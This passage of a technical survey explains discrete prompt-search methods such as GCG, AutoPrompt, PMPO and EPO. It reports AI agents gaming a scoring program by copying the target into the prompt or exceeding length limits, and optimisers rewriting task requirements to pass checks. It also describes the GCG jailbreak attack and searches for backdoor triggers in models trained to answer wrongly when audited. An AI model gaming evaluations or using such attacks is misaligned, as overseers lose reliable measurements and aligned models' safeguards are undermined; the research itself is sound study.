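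For each target, they tried prompts of one, two and three tokens with back-generation, then four, six, eight and ten tokens with GCG, and stopped at the first success. They switched methods because back-generation generally did better up to three tokens and GCG did better from four. GCG also has fewer candidates to score at four tokens. One GCG run scored about 26,000 candidates and took roughly two minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, while back-generation would have to score about 262,000 candidates for a four-token prompt with the Falcon models' 65,536-token vocabulary.

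The table gives the share of targets reached with ten tokens or fewer.

| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the Wikipedia text | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

For the Wikipedia targets, the share out of reach fell by roughly the same proportion with each additional prompt token. For example, if 20% of targets were out of reach at four tokens and 10% at six, about 5% would be out of reach at eight. But the search method changes from back-generation to GCG between three and four tokens, so part of any improvement there may come from the better search rather than the longer prompt.

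A target's original probability poorly predicted how long a prompt it needed. Among the evenly drawn targets that the search reached, tokens near the bottom of the model's ranking needed about as many prompt tokens as those near the top. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

Each success proves that a suitable prompt exists, but a failure rules one out only among one-token prompts, where the search tried every candidate. The percentages in the table are therefore lower bounds on the share of targets that some prompt can produce. The search found no prompt for more than half of the evenly drawn targets, but a better search might have found prompts for many of them.

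Reaching a target is also a fairly weak form of control. A token can be the most likely one with a probability of only 5%, and a model that samples its replies will then usually write something else. The search could also put the target word itself in the prompt, so some successes may just be the model repeating a word. All the targets were single tokens, so the results don't show how often a ten-token prompt could produce a whole sentence.

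Bhargava and colleagues also looked for targets that no prompt could reach. They proved a result for a single self-attention layer, the part of a model where information passes between tokens. The fixed passage contributes to the layer's output, and part of that contribution may point away from the desired output. If that part exceeds a threshold, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. The threshold is proportional to k, so the result rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. The proof does not cover a full model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them, so it does not show which of the failed searches had unreachable targets.

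*GenCtrl* (2026) studies the same question for dialogues, with image generators as well as language models. It distinguishes the outputs a user can get from one starting prompt from those a user can get from any starting prompt, and derives statistical bounds for estimating both from samples. The models it tested were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. This is compatible with the 97% in the earlier experiments, where the search could fit any string of tokens to one passage and had to change only the next token. Finding such a string for each passage does not mean a user can steer whole replies however the conversation starts.

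## Search in which a language model writes the candidates

A language model can rewrite a whole sentence at once, so a search that uses one to write candidates can go from "New York" to "Los Angeles" without first accepting "Los York". Most candidates will also be readable, because the model writes them as ordinary instructions. The search can still score them by target likelihood, using only forward passes.

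### Finding a description of a dataset

Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, used this kind of search to explain patterns in data. Suppose a dataset pairs the input "2 5" with the output "7", and "3 1" with "4". The search looks for an instruction, such as "Add the inputs", that makes the correct outputs likely:

1. Show a language model an example from the dataset, followed by a phrase such as "To compute the output from the input,", and sample several continuations.
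2. Use each continuation as a prompt and add up the log-probabilities of the correct outputs.
3. Keep the best few, cut each one off at a random point and have the model write new endings.
4. Repeat until the scores stop improving.

For example, if "Sum in order" scores well, the search might shorten it to "Sum" and get "Sum the numbers" in the next round.

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, generated the candidates, which were each six tokens long. Singh and colleagues counted a description as correct if it contained a keyword for the task, such as "add", "sum" or "+" for addition. The table shows how often the top-ranked description was correct.

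| Collection of tasks | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Sampling without reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic maths | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| Allen NLI language tasks | 37% | 7% | 1% |
| Instruction induction | 28% | 8% | 1% |

AutoPrompt is an early gradient-guided token search. The method in the last column uses much the same proposals as iPrompt's first step, so most of the rise from 3% to 60% on maths must come from scoring the descriptions and rewriting the best ones. Checking for a keyword is a lenient test, because a muddled sentence can contain the word "sum". But four doctoral students also rated the descriptions for accuracy and clarity, and they gave iPrompt's much higher marks.

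The method assumes that an accurate description makes the correct outputs more likely, which holds only if the model can follow the description. Singh and colleagues checked this with instructions of the form "Return the ___ of the inputs". GPT-J and the larger GPT-3 got the answers right only when the blank contained the correct word, while smaller models did badly whatever word was in the blank. A failed search may therefore mean that the model can't do the task, even if the data has a simple pattern.

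Descriptions found with GPT-J also helped GPT-3. On the maths tasks, GPT-3 scored 62.1% with iPrompt's descriptions, 40.8% with AutoPrompt's and 76.0% with the correct ones. But on the Allen NLI tasks it scored only 11.7% with iPrompt's descriptions, against 37.6% with the correct ones.

### How PMPO rewrites a prompt

PMPO, short for Probabilistic Metric Prompt Optimization, looks for instructions that improve a model's performance. It starts from an existing prompt, and in each round it uses the loss to decide what to rewrite as well as which version to keep:

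1. **Mask.** The model marks up to five self-contained parts of the prompt, such as a rule or an example. The search replaces one part at a time with a mask marker and measures how much the loss changes.
2. **Find hard examples.** The search picks the three training examples with the highest loss under the current prompt.
3. **Rewrite.** For each hard example, the model receives the task description, the current prompt, the example with its correct answer and the results of the masking. It writes four new versions of the prompt.
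4. **Select.** The search scores all twelve new versions on the training examples and replaces the current prompt if the best of them has a lower loss.

Suppose the current prompt, "Answer the question. Think step by step. Be polite.", has a loss of 1.50. If masking "Think step by step" raises the loss to 1.80, that sentence was helping. If masking "Be polite" lowers it to 1.46, the prompt is slightly better without it. Masking one part at a time can mislead when two parts give the same instruction, because removing either one may barely change the loss, even though removing both would raise it a lot.

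For tasks with correct answers, the loss is the cross-entropy of the correct answer, summed over its tokens and averaged over the training examples. When the data consists of pairs of replies, the search uses a different loss. Writing x for the prompt, u for the task input, y⁺ for the preferred reply and y⁻ for the rejected one:

Preference loss = −log σ(β × [log P(y⁺ | x, u) − log P(y⁻ | x, u)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

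Zhao and colleagues set the scaling factor β to 1 throughout. The loss is then 2.13 when the preferred reply is behind by 2 in log-likelihood, 0.69 when the two are level, and 0.13 when the preferred reply is ahead by 2. At a lead of 15 the loss is almost zero, so widening a lead that is already clear reduces it very little. Most of the loss comes from pairs in which the rejected reply is ahead or close behind.

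A search of 20 rounds tries at most 240 new prompts. Each GCG run in Bhargava and colleagues' experiments scored about 26,000 prompts, although for a single target instead of a whole training set. With 50 training examples, PMPO's scoring and masking take up to about 18,000 forward passes, and a full run took about 20 minutes on one H800 GPU. Zhao and colleagues' statement that the method needs no output sampling is true only of the scoring step, because the model still has to generate every new prompt.

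In the May 2025 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that selects prompts by loss, but they write in the text that the best candidate is the one "measured by loss or accuracy". They don't say whether any experiments used accuracy. If any did, the results are not a pure test of likelihood as a score. They published a later version in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

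### What PMPO achieved

The main test was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks including logic puzzles, arithmetic and questions about language. The table gives mean accuracy for the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| PMPO | 0.806 |
| EvoPrompt, which has a model mutate and combine prompts | 0.780 |
| Step-Back, a fixed prompt that asks for general principles first | 0.773 |
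| OPRO, which has a model propose prompts from earlier prompts and their scores | 0.770 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.752 |
| A request for the answer alone | 0.593 |

PMPO had the best score on 11 of the 23 tasks, including three ties. Its search began with "Let's think step by step", and on three tasks the prompt it returned scored lower than that sentence. The largest drop was on a task about ambiguous pronouns, from 0.776 to 0.736. Most of the improvement over a prompt that asks only for the answer came from the starting sentence rather than the search.

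The results on school maths problems are too close to separate the methods. On GSM8K, PMPO scored 0.940, while APE, an earlier search that also has a model write instructions, scored 0.939. A baseline labelled "Textguard", probably TextGrad, also scored 0.939. The test has 1,319 problems, so PMPO's lead is one or two problems. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, PMPO beat "Let's think step by step" by one question out of 254.

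The preference loss seemed to help more with open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies with reference replies, the optimised prompt raised Qwen's win rate from 31.81% to 51.52%. The labels on the training pairs also came from a language model's feedback, so part of the gain may come from a style that such judges rate highly.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one after another. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 80.63% to 79.05% without masking, to 77.96% when they also stopped analysing hard examples, and to 76.74% when they removed the preference loss as well. These tests support using the loss to guide the rewriting, but they don't show how much likelihood helps as a score, because none of them replaced likelihood with accuracy while keeping everything else the same.

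In a worked example on AQUA-RAT, the search reduced the loss from 1.974 for "Let's think step by step" to 1.796 by round 19. If these figures are averages per token, as is likely, target tokens became about 1.2 times as likely on average. By then the prompt was a numbered procedure for solving maths problems "such as finding the curved surface area", although AQUA-RAT covers algebra problems of many kinds. The phrase probably came from one of the hard examples, even though the rewriting model was instructed not to specialise in the examples it saw. The search kept the phrase because the prompt containing it had the lowest loss.

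### Scoring by accuracy, proposing by criticism

Most searches in which a model writes the prompts judge the answers that the prompts produce instead of computing a target likelihood.

GrIPS, a slightly older kind of search, edits an instruction by substituting phrases and keeps the edits that improve a score, based mainly on accuracy, on a small set of examples. ProTeGi has a language model examine the current prompt's mistakes, write a criticism, and rewrite the prompt to address it. It then tests the new prompts for accuracy and keeps the best. The criticism guides the proposal of new prompts, as masking and hard examples do in PMPO.

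GEPA, a more recent method, also rewrites prompts after a model has reflected on records of earlier attempts.

### Why textual gradients are not gradients

ProTeGi's inventors compared its written criticism to a gradient, and later software such as TextGrad extended the comparison to imitate a full backward pass. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, set out the analogy in three requests to a language model:

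1. Ask how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. This stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the answer.
2. Ask how the prompt should change to improve the answer in that way. This stands for the chain rule, which lets a backward pass carry gradients from one part of a computation to the part before it.
3. Ask for a new prompt that follows the advice. This stands for a step of gradient descent.

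A real gradient is a list of numbers, so a program can add two gradients, measure the angle between them or take a step half as long. A criticism such as "the answers are too vague" has no length or angle, and a program can add it to another criticism only by putting one after the other. The chain rule is a theorem, and a small enough step against a nonzero gradient reduces the loss, but nothing guarantees that a model's advice about a prompt will improve the answers.

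The difference matters when a prompt has to satisfy several criteria. Some training methods detect when the gradients for two tasks point in conflicting directions and remove the conflicting part. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) points out that these methods do not apply to criticism written in words. If one criticism asks for shorter answers and another asks for more examples, a model has to decide how to handle the conflict.

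An analogy can still be useful if it correctly predicts how the method behaves, so Melcer and colleagues tested several of its predictions using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took questions from GPQA Diamond, which covers expert-level science, and from two harder successors to BIG-Bench Hard tasks. One of these tests arithmetic, and the other, Web of Lies, involves working out who is lying.

| Change to the method | Prediction if criticism works like a gradient | Result |
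|---|---|---|
| Ask for a new prompt in one request instead of three | Accuracy falls | Accuracy fell significantly on Web of Lies only |
| Supply wrong answers as the correct ones | Accuracy falls sharply | No significant fall on any of the three |
| Repeat the same 30 training questions ten times | The prompt overfits to them | Training accuracy stayed about the same after one pass |

The result with wrong answers weakens the analogy most. A numerical gradient computed from wrong labels moves a model towards those labels, but the prompts here didn't pick up the wrong answers even after 100 steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that criticism mostly leads to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to finish, which a model can give without knowing the right answer. Consistent with this, asking a model to improve the prompt without any training questions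 raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond and arithmetic, though criticism did better on arithmetic and Web of Lies.

Melcer and colleagues could have missed a fall in accuracy. For the basic version, which uses each new prompt without checking it, they ran every variant 30 times and had a 79% chance of detecting a large fall in any one comparison. For the version that first tests prompts on separate validation questions, they ran each variant only five times and had a 12% chance. They also used only one model.

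The basic version has no scoring step, so labels can affect a prompt only through the criticism. PMPO uses the labels to compute the loss, so wrong labels would directly change which prompt is selected. Melcer and colleagues found a hint of this effect in one exploratory test. When they used wrong answers for the validation questions as well as the training questions, accuracy fell on arithmetic, though not significantly on the other two tasks.

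A false instruction can also raise accuracy. One of the best prompts for Web of Lies included an instruction that the puzzles always have definite answers and that the model should never accept "unknown" too soon, although "unknown" is sometimes correct. The instruction came from a round in which another model, acting as critic, wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a definite answer. It still helped on average because the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". It was the only one of the prompt's eight sections that clearly affected accuracy.

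### Model size and the room for improvement

Larger models may gain less from a better prompt. Zhao and colleagues ran PMPO separately on five models and tried each resulting prompt on all five. They used Navigate, a BIG-Bench Hard task in which the model must decide whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point.

| Model answering the questions | Accuracy with the worst prompt | Accuracy with the best prompt |
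|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.464 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.584 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.896 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.948 | 0.980 |

The smallest model did little better than guessing with any prompt. Among the others, the gap between the best and worst prompts fell from 19 points to 3 as the models grew. This is partly because the largest model was close to a perfect score, so its prompt might matter more on a harder task. The largest model had an accuracy of 0.972 with the prompt that PMPO found using the smallest model, almost as high as the 0.980 it had with its own prompt.

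*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) provides another comparison on IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. GPT-4o met all of a request's requirements 39.9% of the time with the original wording and 91.5% on average with prompts optimised by the paper's method. The newer GPT-5 scored 82.4% with the original wording, so no prompt could raise its score by more than 17.6 points. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because Singhal and colleagues chose requests that GPT-4o sometimes failed.

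A stronger model can also write better candidates. When GPT-4o both judged the outputs and rewrote the prompts, replacing the rewriter with GPT-5 improved performance by 11.5%, while replacing the judge improved it by 6.1%. Melcer and colleagues note that earlier work with older models found steady gains over many steps, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a fairly complex prompt on its first attempt and improved it little after that. If that pattern holds for newer models, most of the benefit may come from asking a good model for a prompt rather than from the search.

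### Prompts that game the evaluation

PrefPO searches for prompts without using target likelihood. It keeps a pool of prompts and compares them in pairs. A judge model receives the outputs of two prompts, but not the prompts, and picks the output that better meets a written list of criteria. Another model uses the judge's comments to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

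Singhal and colleagues compared PrefPO with TextGrad on IFEval-Hard and found that both often changed the task to make it easier to pass. They call this prompt hacking. For example, if a request set a limit of 300 words, an optimised prompt might ask for 200. TextGrad turned a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65, and also banned words that the original had allowed.

| Prompts | Passed all 20 runs | Flagged as prompt hacking | Length relative to the original |
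|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 86% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 37% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO with an instruction to change as little as possible | 75.7% | 31% | 2.2 times |

GPT-4.1 flagged the prompts with no human check, and it also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimiser had changed. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, and Singhal and colleagues were testing their own method against a competitor. The difference in flagging rates between TextGrad and PrefPO is still large, but their pass rates are too close to tell apart.

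Some of these changes are arguably sensible. A 200-word reply meets a 300-word limit, and a person who wanted to be sure of passing might leave the same margin. But someone reading the optimised prompt would misunderstand what the task requires, and the model may leave out something useful to meet a limit that isn't part of the task. The program that checks the replies can't detect either problem.

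Under likelihood scoring, a prompt can lower the average loss just by shifting the model's predictions toward the training set's overall mix of answers. Such a prompt may be a clear sentence, so checking only whether it reads well won't reveal the problem. Testing it on questions with a different mix of answers would be more likely to do so.

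## Gradient-guided token search

A gradient-guided token search uses a backward pass to choose its candidates, instead of drawing tokens at random or having another model write sentences. One pass estimates how much the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed at each position in the prompt.

### One backward pass for every swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used such estimates to find small spelling changes that make a text classifier give the wrong label. In one example, the classifier labelled a sentence about a South African township's centenary as world news. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it label the sentence as science and technology with 95% confidence.

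The method first writes each token (in HotFlip, each character) as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, where the chosen token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. In a vocabulary of four tokens, the third one is (0, 0, 1, 0). A model normally looks up the token's vector in a table, and a program can't take the gradient of a lookup. But as *ADAPT* explains, multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same result, because the zeros remove every row except the chosen one. Using this multiplication instead of the lookup lets a program take the gradient.

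The gradient then has one number for each entry, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that entry rose slightly. Swapping token a for token b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1. Writing g for the gradient's numbers, the first-order estimate is:

Predicted change in loss = g(b) − g(a)

Suppose the gradient at one position is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, −1.3) and the position now holds the third token. The estimate is +0.1 for swapping in the first token, −0.6 for the second and −1.4 for the fourth, so the fourth looks best.

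For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, one forward and one backward pass give estimates for all roughly 500,000 possible swaps.

HotFlip chooses changes using the estimates alone, without first measuring the true loss of the competing changes. To change several characters, it runs a beam search that recalculates the gradient after each change and adds up the estimates. These estimates were good enough for changing characters. When the search could change up to a tenth of each text, it fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong labels given with at least 90% confidence.

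### AutoPrompt checks a shortlist

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the estimates only to shortlist tokens, then measured each shortlisted token exactly. It worked with masked language models, which fill in blanks in a text, and looked for a few extra tokens that would help the model fill in the right label. The same tokens had to work for every input in the task.

AutoPrompt changes one of these extra tokens at a time. It uses a batch of training examples to estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary token in that position and shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates. It then tries all k on a second batch and keeps the one that makes the correct labels most likely, so a token that happened to suit the first batch has to work on the second as well. Shin and colleagues set k to 10 or 100 when they searched for prompts to classify film reviews.

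The model RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of the reviews correctly with the prompt AutoPrompt found, and 85.2% with a prompt Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. The best extra tokens were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the search, because AutoPrompt also selected the words that stood for "positive" and "negative", while the handwritten prompt used one pair chosen by intuition.

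AutoPrompt calculates its estimates from the gradient with respect to the current token's vector. It takes the dot product of this gradient with each candidate token's vector, multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. A short derivation in *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this dot product equals the candidate's entry in the one-hot gradient, so the two calculations always rank tokens the same way. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless presents them as different ways of estimating the loss.

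### How GCG works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. A coordinate here is one position in the prompt. The method repeats these steps:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass on the current prompt to get the gradient's number for every token at every position.
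2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative numbers.
3. Make a batch of B candidates. Each is a copy of the current prompt in which one randomly chosen position has a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run a forward pass on each candidate to measure its true loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new current prompt.

Step 2 can ignore g(a), the current token's number, because it is the same for every swap at a given position. It would matter only if the method compared estimates across positions, as HotFlip does.

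If the prompt has ten tokens and k is 256, the shortlists contain 2,560 of about 500,000 possible swaps. A batch of 256 candidates tests at most a tenth of the shortlisted swaps. Over 1,000 steps, the search runs 256,000 forward passes to evaluate candidates, plus 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes to compute gradients. The whole run takes about half as many forward passes as an exhaustive search would need to choose one swap.

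GCG uses the gradient only to choose the tokens on each shortlist. It then samples uniformly from the shortlist, so it is no more likely to test the token with the best estimate than the one ranked 256th.

In the published algorithm, the best candidate replaces the current prompt even if its loss is higher. This lets the search leave a prompt that no single swap can improve, but the last prompt may not be the best one found. Saving the best prompt during the search avoids losing it.

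*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the search can stop once the target's likelihood exceeds 0.5, because a model that always picks the most likely next token is then certain to write the target. The likelihood is a product of token probabilities, so it can exceed 0.5 only if each of them does, which makes every target token more likely than all its rivals combined. In practice, Jones and colleagues found that the model often wrote the target at much lower likelihoods too.

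GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in how it chooses positions. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests all its candidate tokens there, while GCG spreads its candidates across the prompt. With 256 forward passes and a ten-token prompt, AutoPrompt would test 256 tokens in one position, and GCG would test about 26 in each of the ten. Zou and colleagues found that GCG did much better with the same number of candidates, although they compared the methods only in safety tests on chat models. A likely reason is that many positions have no helpful swap at a given step, so AutoPrompt makes no progress when it picks one of them.

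### When the estimate is wrong

A small example shows how a straight-line estimate can mislead a search when the loss is curved. Suppose each token's vector is a single number e, the loss is (e − 1)², and the current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 1. The slope there is −2, so the estimate predicts that the loss will fall by 2 for every unit that e increases. Three other tokens are available:

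| Token at | Predicted change in loss | True change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | +3 | 4 |

Although the token at 3 has the best estimate, it is the worst choice because it lies far beyond the bottom of the curve. Each estimate is too low by the square of the distance moved, so the errors for the three tokens are 0.25, 1 and 9.

If the shortlist holds only one token, the search moves to 3 and the loss rises to 4. The slope at 3 is +4, so the estimated fall in loss is 8 for the token at 1, 10 for the token at 0.5 and 12 for the token at 0. The search returns to 0 and repeats the same two moves forever. Requiring each swap to lower the loss would stop the loop, but the search would then stay at 0.

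With a shortlist of two, the search would measure the true loss at both 3 and 1 and choose 1, the best token available. Exact scoring can correct a bad ranking only if the shortlist contains a good token, and in GCG the random batch must also include that token.

Xu and colleagues analysed a related fault in how GCG ranks tokens. Real token vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a swap has a direction as well as a length. The dot product depends on both how far the swap moves and how closely it follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Suppose that direction is east, with a slope of 1. One token is 1 unit east of the current token, and another is 2 units east and 3 units north. The predicted falls in loss are 1 and 2, so the second token ranks higher although most of its movement is sideways. The estimate assumes that moving sideways doesn't affect the loss, which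 is safe only over very short distances.

To address this, Xu and colleagues shortlist the tokens that line up best with the downhill direction, whatever their distance, and then sample from the shortlist, favouring larger downhill steps. They report that this raised success rates and reduced the number of steps in their safety tests. It would not help in the one-dimensional example. All three tokens there lie exactly in the downhill direction, so the shortlist would keep them all and the sampling would still favour the token at 3.

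Wu and colleagues limit the distance instead. They look for glitch tokens, which a model can't reliably repeat when asked to, and estimate scores only for the 32 tokens whose vectors are closest to the current token's. They argue that AutoPrompt and GCG need large batches because both apply the estimate to tokens too far away for it to be accurate. In the example, a search limited to the two nearest tokens would consider those at 0.5 and 1 and correctly rank the one at 1 first. But a useful, distant token may take several moves to reach, or may never come within range. Wu and colleagues searched for single tokens, so their results are only indirect evidence about whole prompts.

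ARCA, the search method that Jones and colleagues designed, calculates the gradient with several random tokens in the position and averages the results. In the example, the slopes at 0, 0.5, 1 and 3 are −2, −1, 0 and 4, which average 0.25. This positive average correctly ranks the token at 3 last, but wrongly ranks 0.5 above 1. Jones and colleagues found that averaging worked better than using the current token's gradient alone. An average still describes a straight line, though, so it can't identify a lowest point in the middle of a curve.

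ARCA also computes part of the score exactly instead of estimating it. When the score includes a token's probability given the words before it, a single forward pass gives that probability for every token in the vocabulary. The gradient is then needed only to estimate how the token would affect the text that follows. A gradient with respect to the token's vector alone would leave out the token's own probability.

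A one-dimensional curve shows how the estimate can fail, but researchers have had to measure how often it fails in a real model.

### Adding a fluency term

*Fluent dreaming for language models* introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which extends GCG with a fluency term. Writing f(x) for whatever the searcher wants to increase, λ for the fluency weight and n for the number of tokens in the prompt, the score is:

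Score = f(x) + (λ/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The function f can be the activity of a neuron in the model, or a target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. The second part is λ times the prompt's average log-probability per token.

EPO keeps eight prompts, each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In each step, it calculates a gradient for each prompt, including the fluency term, and makes 32 candidates from each using the same kind of swap as GCG. For each λ, it then scores all 256 candidates and keeps the best. A candidate from a garbled prompt can therefore replace a readable one, and the same candidate can fill several of the eight places. The search did substantially worse when each candidate could fill only one place. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0.

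In the main experiments, EPO ran for 300 steps and scored 76,800 candidates. One run with Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, took about 200 seconds on a single GPU. The results form a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts in which none beats another on both fluency and effect. The table shows four prompts from a search for ones that make "dog" the next word. The researchers banned "dog" from the prompts because otherwise the search often just repeated it.

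| Prompt | Probability of "dog" relative to its closest rival | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 0.2 times | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 2.6 times | 91 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 26 times | 208 |
| canine reading Bh triv … The | 101 times | 18,840 |

The first two prompts differ by only one word. Replacing "a" with "your" makes "dog" about 13 times as likely relative to the most likely alternative and reduces fluency only slightly. The last prompt has by far the strongest effect, but it contains stray punctuation and is close to gibberish. Ordinary 12-token pieces of text typically have a perplexity of about 40, so even the most fluent prompt here is slightly unusual.

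EPO often gets stuck, so every 30 steps it restarts by picking a random weight and keeping only the best prompt at that weight. Ten steps later, the prompts are usually better at every level of fluency than before the restart. But single runs are unreliable even with restarts. When the researchers ran EPO 60 times on the same neuron, starting from different random prompts, the highest activation it reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

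In the researchers' rough experience, a smaller shortlist (a lower k) made the search settle faster but gave much less fluent prompts. They used a k of 512 for EPO, compared with 32 in their work on attacks, and suggested starting with a small shortlist and enlarging it during the search.

### Adding a second model to the proposal step

EPO still changes one token at a time, so it has trouble when two tokens have to change together. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tried to solve this by having another model rewrite larger parts of the prompts from time to time. They developed two versions:

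- **EPO-Assist** gives GPT-4o the current prompts and their scores every 50 steps. GPT-4o writes new variations, some close to the best prompts and some freer, and the search then refines them with gradients.
- **EPO-Inpainting** finds the tokens that activate the target feature most and keeps the top quarter of them every 15 steps. It also keeps each remaining token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a model that fills in gaps using the words on both sides, replaces the rest, which is about 56% of the prompt on average.

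Graham and colleagues tested these methods on features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a language model's internal activity into many features. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept, such as celebrities or the German language. For a given feature, they searched for a text that activated it as strongly as possible. They counted only texts whose average negative log-probability per token was between 3 and 9, because the lower limit excludes repetitive text and the upper limit excludes gibberish.

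| Comparison | Stronger activation | Weaker activation | 95% interval for "stronger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting against EPO | 60% of features | 37% | 50.5% to 69.6% |
| EPO-Assist against EPO | 57% | 38% | 47.4% to 66.3% |
| EPO-Inpainting against EPO-Assist | 56% | 42% | 46.0% to 65.7% |

Both versions probably improve on EPO, but only modestly, and the test doesn't show which is better. The results cover 102 features of one small Gemma model, while the full benchmark has 205 features from two models.

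Plain GCG produced weaker activations than EPO on more than 90% of the features where Graham and colleagues could compare them. This was partly because most of GCG's prompts were not fluent enough to count. GCG also kept only one prompt at a time while EPO kept eight, so it may have tested fewer candidates.

The ranking changed when the researchers used the average activation across the text instead of the highest activation at any one token. EPO-Inpainting then beat EPO on 53.5% of features, while EPO-Assist and EPO were almost level. GCG beat all three on 60% to 68% of features, even with the same limits on fluency. The benefit of the second model therefore depends on how the searcher defines the target.

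The extra models add little time. An EPO step took 1.05 seconds, a call to LLaDA 0.55 seconds and a call to GPT-4o 6.8 seconds. Because the models are not called at every step, LLaDA slows the search by about 3% and GPT-4o by about 13%.

Another test used short stories with one sentence that the search could change. In one story, a hiker named Max reaches a summit, and the goal was to make the model predict that he was "injured" instead of "triumphant". EPO replaced a sentence about Max checking the weather and packing extra water with "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

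EPO-Assist did better than EPO on 68.8% of the stories, but GPT-4o working alone beat EPO-Assist on 83.3%. GPT-4o had an important advantage when working alone, because Graham and colleagues told it which word they wanted, while in EPO-Assist it had to infer the word from the prompts the search had already found. On the autoencoder features, where GPT-4o got only an automatically written description and some example texts, it did far worse than EPO. A language model can work without gradients when someone can describe the goal in words, but an internal feature may have no accurate description.

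EPO-Assist's advantage on the stories came largely from fluency. Its average effect on the target word was slightly smaller than EPO's, at 1.65 against 1.80 on a logarithmic scale. But about 1,600 of its sentences met the fluency limits, compared with 374 of EPO's, so it had more chances to produce a strong one for each story. EPO also more often took the shortcut of putting the target word into the sentence, doing so in eight of 20 sampled stories, compared with two for EPO-Assist.

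Neither EPO nor GCG did well when a partly correct prompt scored no better than a wrong one. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt. When the password was "flower", EPO found it in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither ever found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". If half of a password has no effect on the answers, the gradient doesn't steer the search toward prompts that contain that half.

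Another of these models gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO failed to find such a log when it searched for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. Graham and colleagues then used training examples to identify a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished audit logs from other text, and had EPO search for prompts that pushed the activity in that direction. The resulting prompts produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases, but the researchers needed examples of the trigger to find the direction.

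## How much the gradient helps

The cleanest way to measure how much the gradient helps is to run the same search twice, once with the gradient and once with something else in its place. Most published comparisons are between complete methods, which usually differ in several other ways too.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison uses the same objective and prompt length for both searches, because a longer prompt offers more ways to reach the target. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), for example, set the length to about 30 tokens for GCG and for two methods that optimise continuous vectors and then convert them to text.

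The starting prompt and the rules of the search matter just as much. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new search algorithms, and a program scored each one by the loss it reached with a fixed amount of computing. Each target was ten random tokens, so a search could not benefit from its meaning. The target fit inside the 15-token prompt, however, and GPT-5.5 wrote a search that started with a copy of the target in the prompt. This search reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, compared with 2.10 for the best algorithm GPT-5.5 wrote without the shortcut. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the training loss by lengthening the prompt beyond the limit, trying many random seeds and starting each search from the previous best prompt. These gains did not carry over to new test cases.

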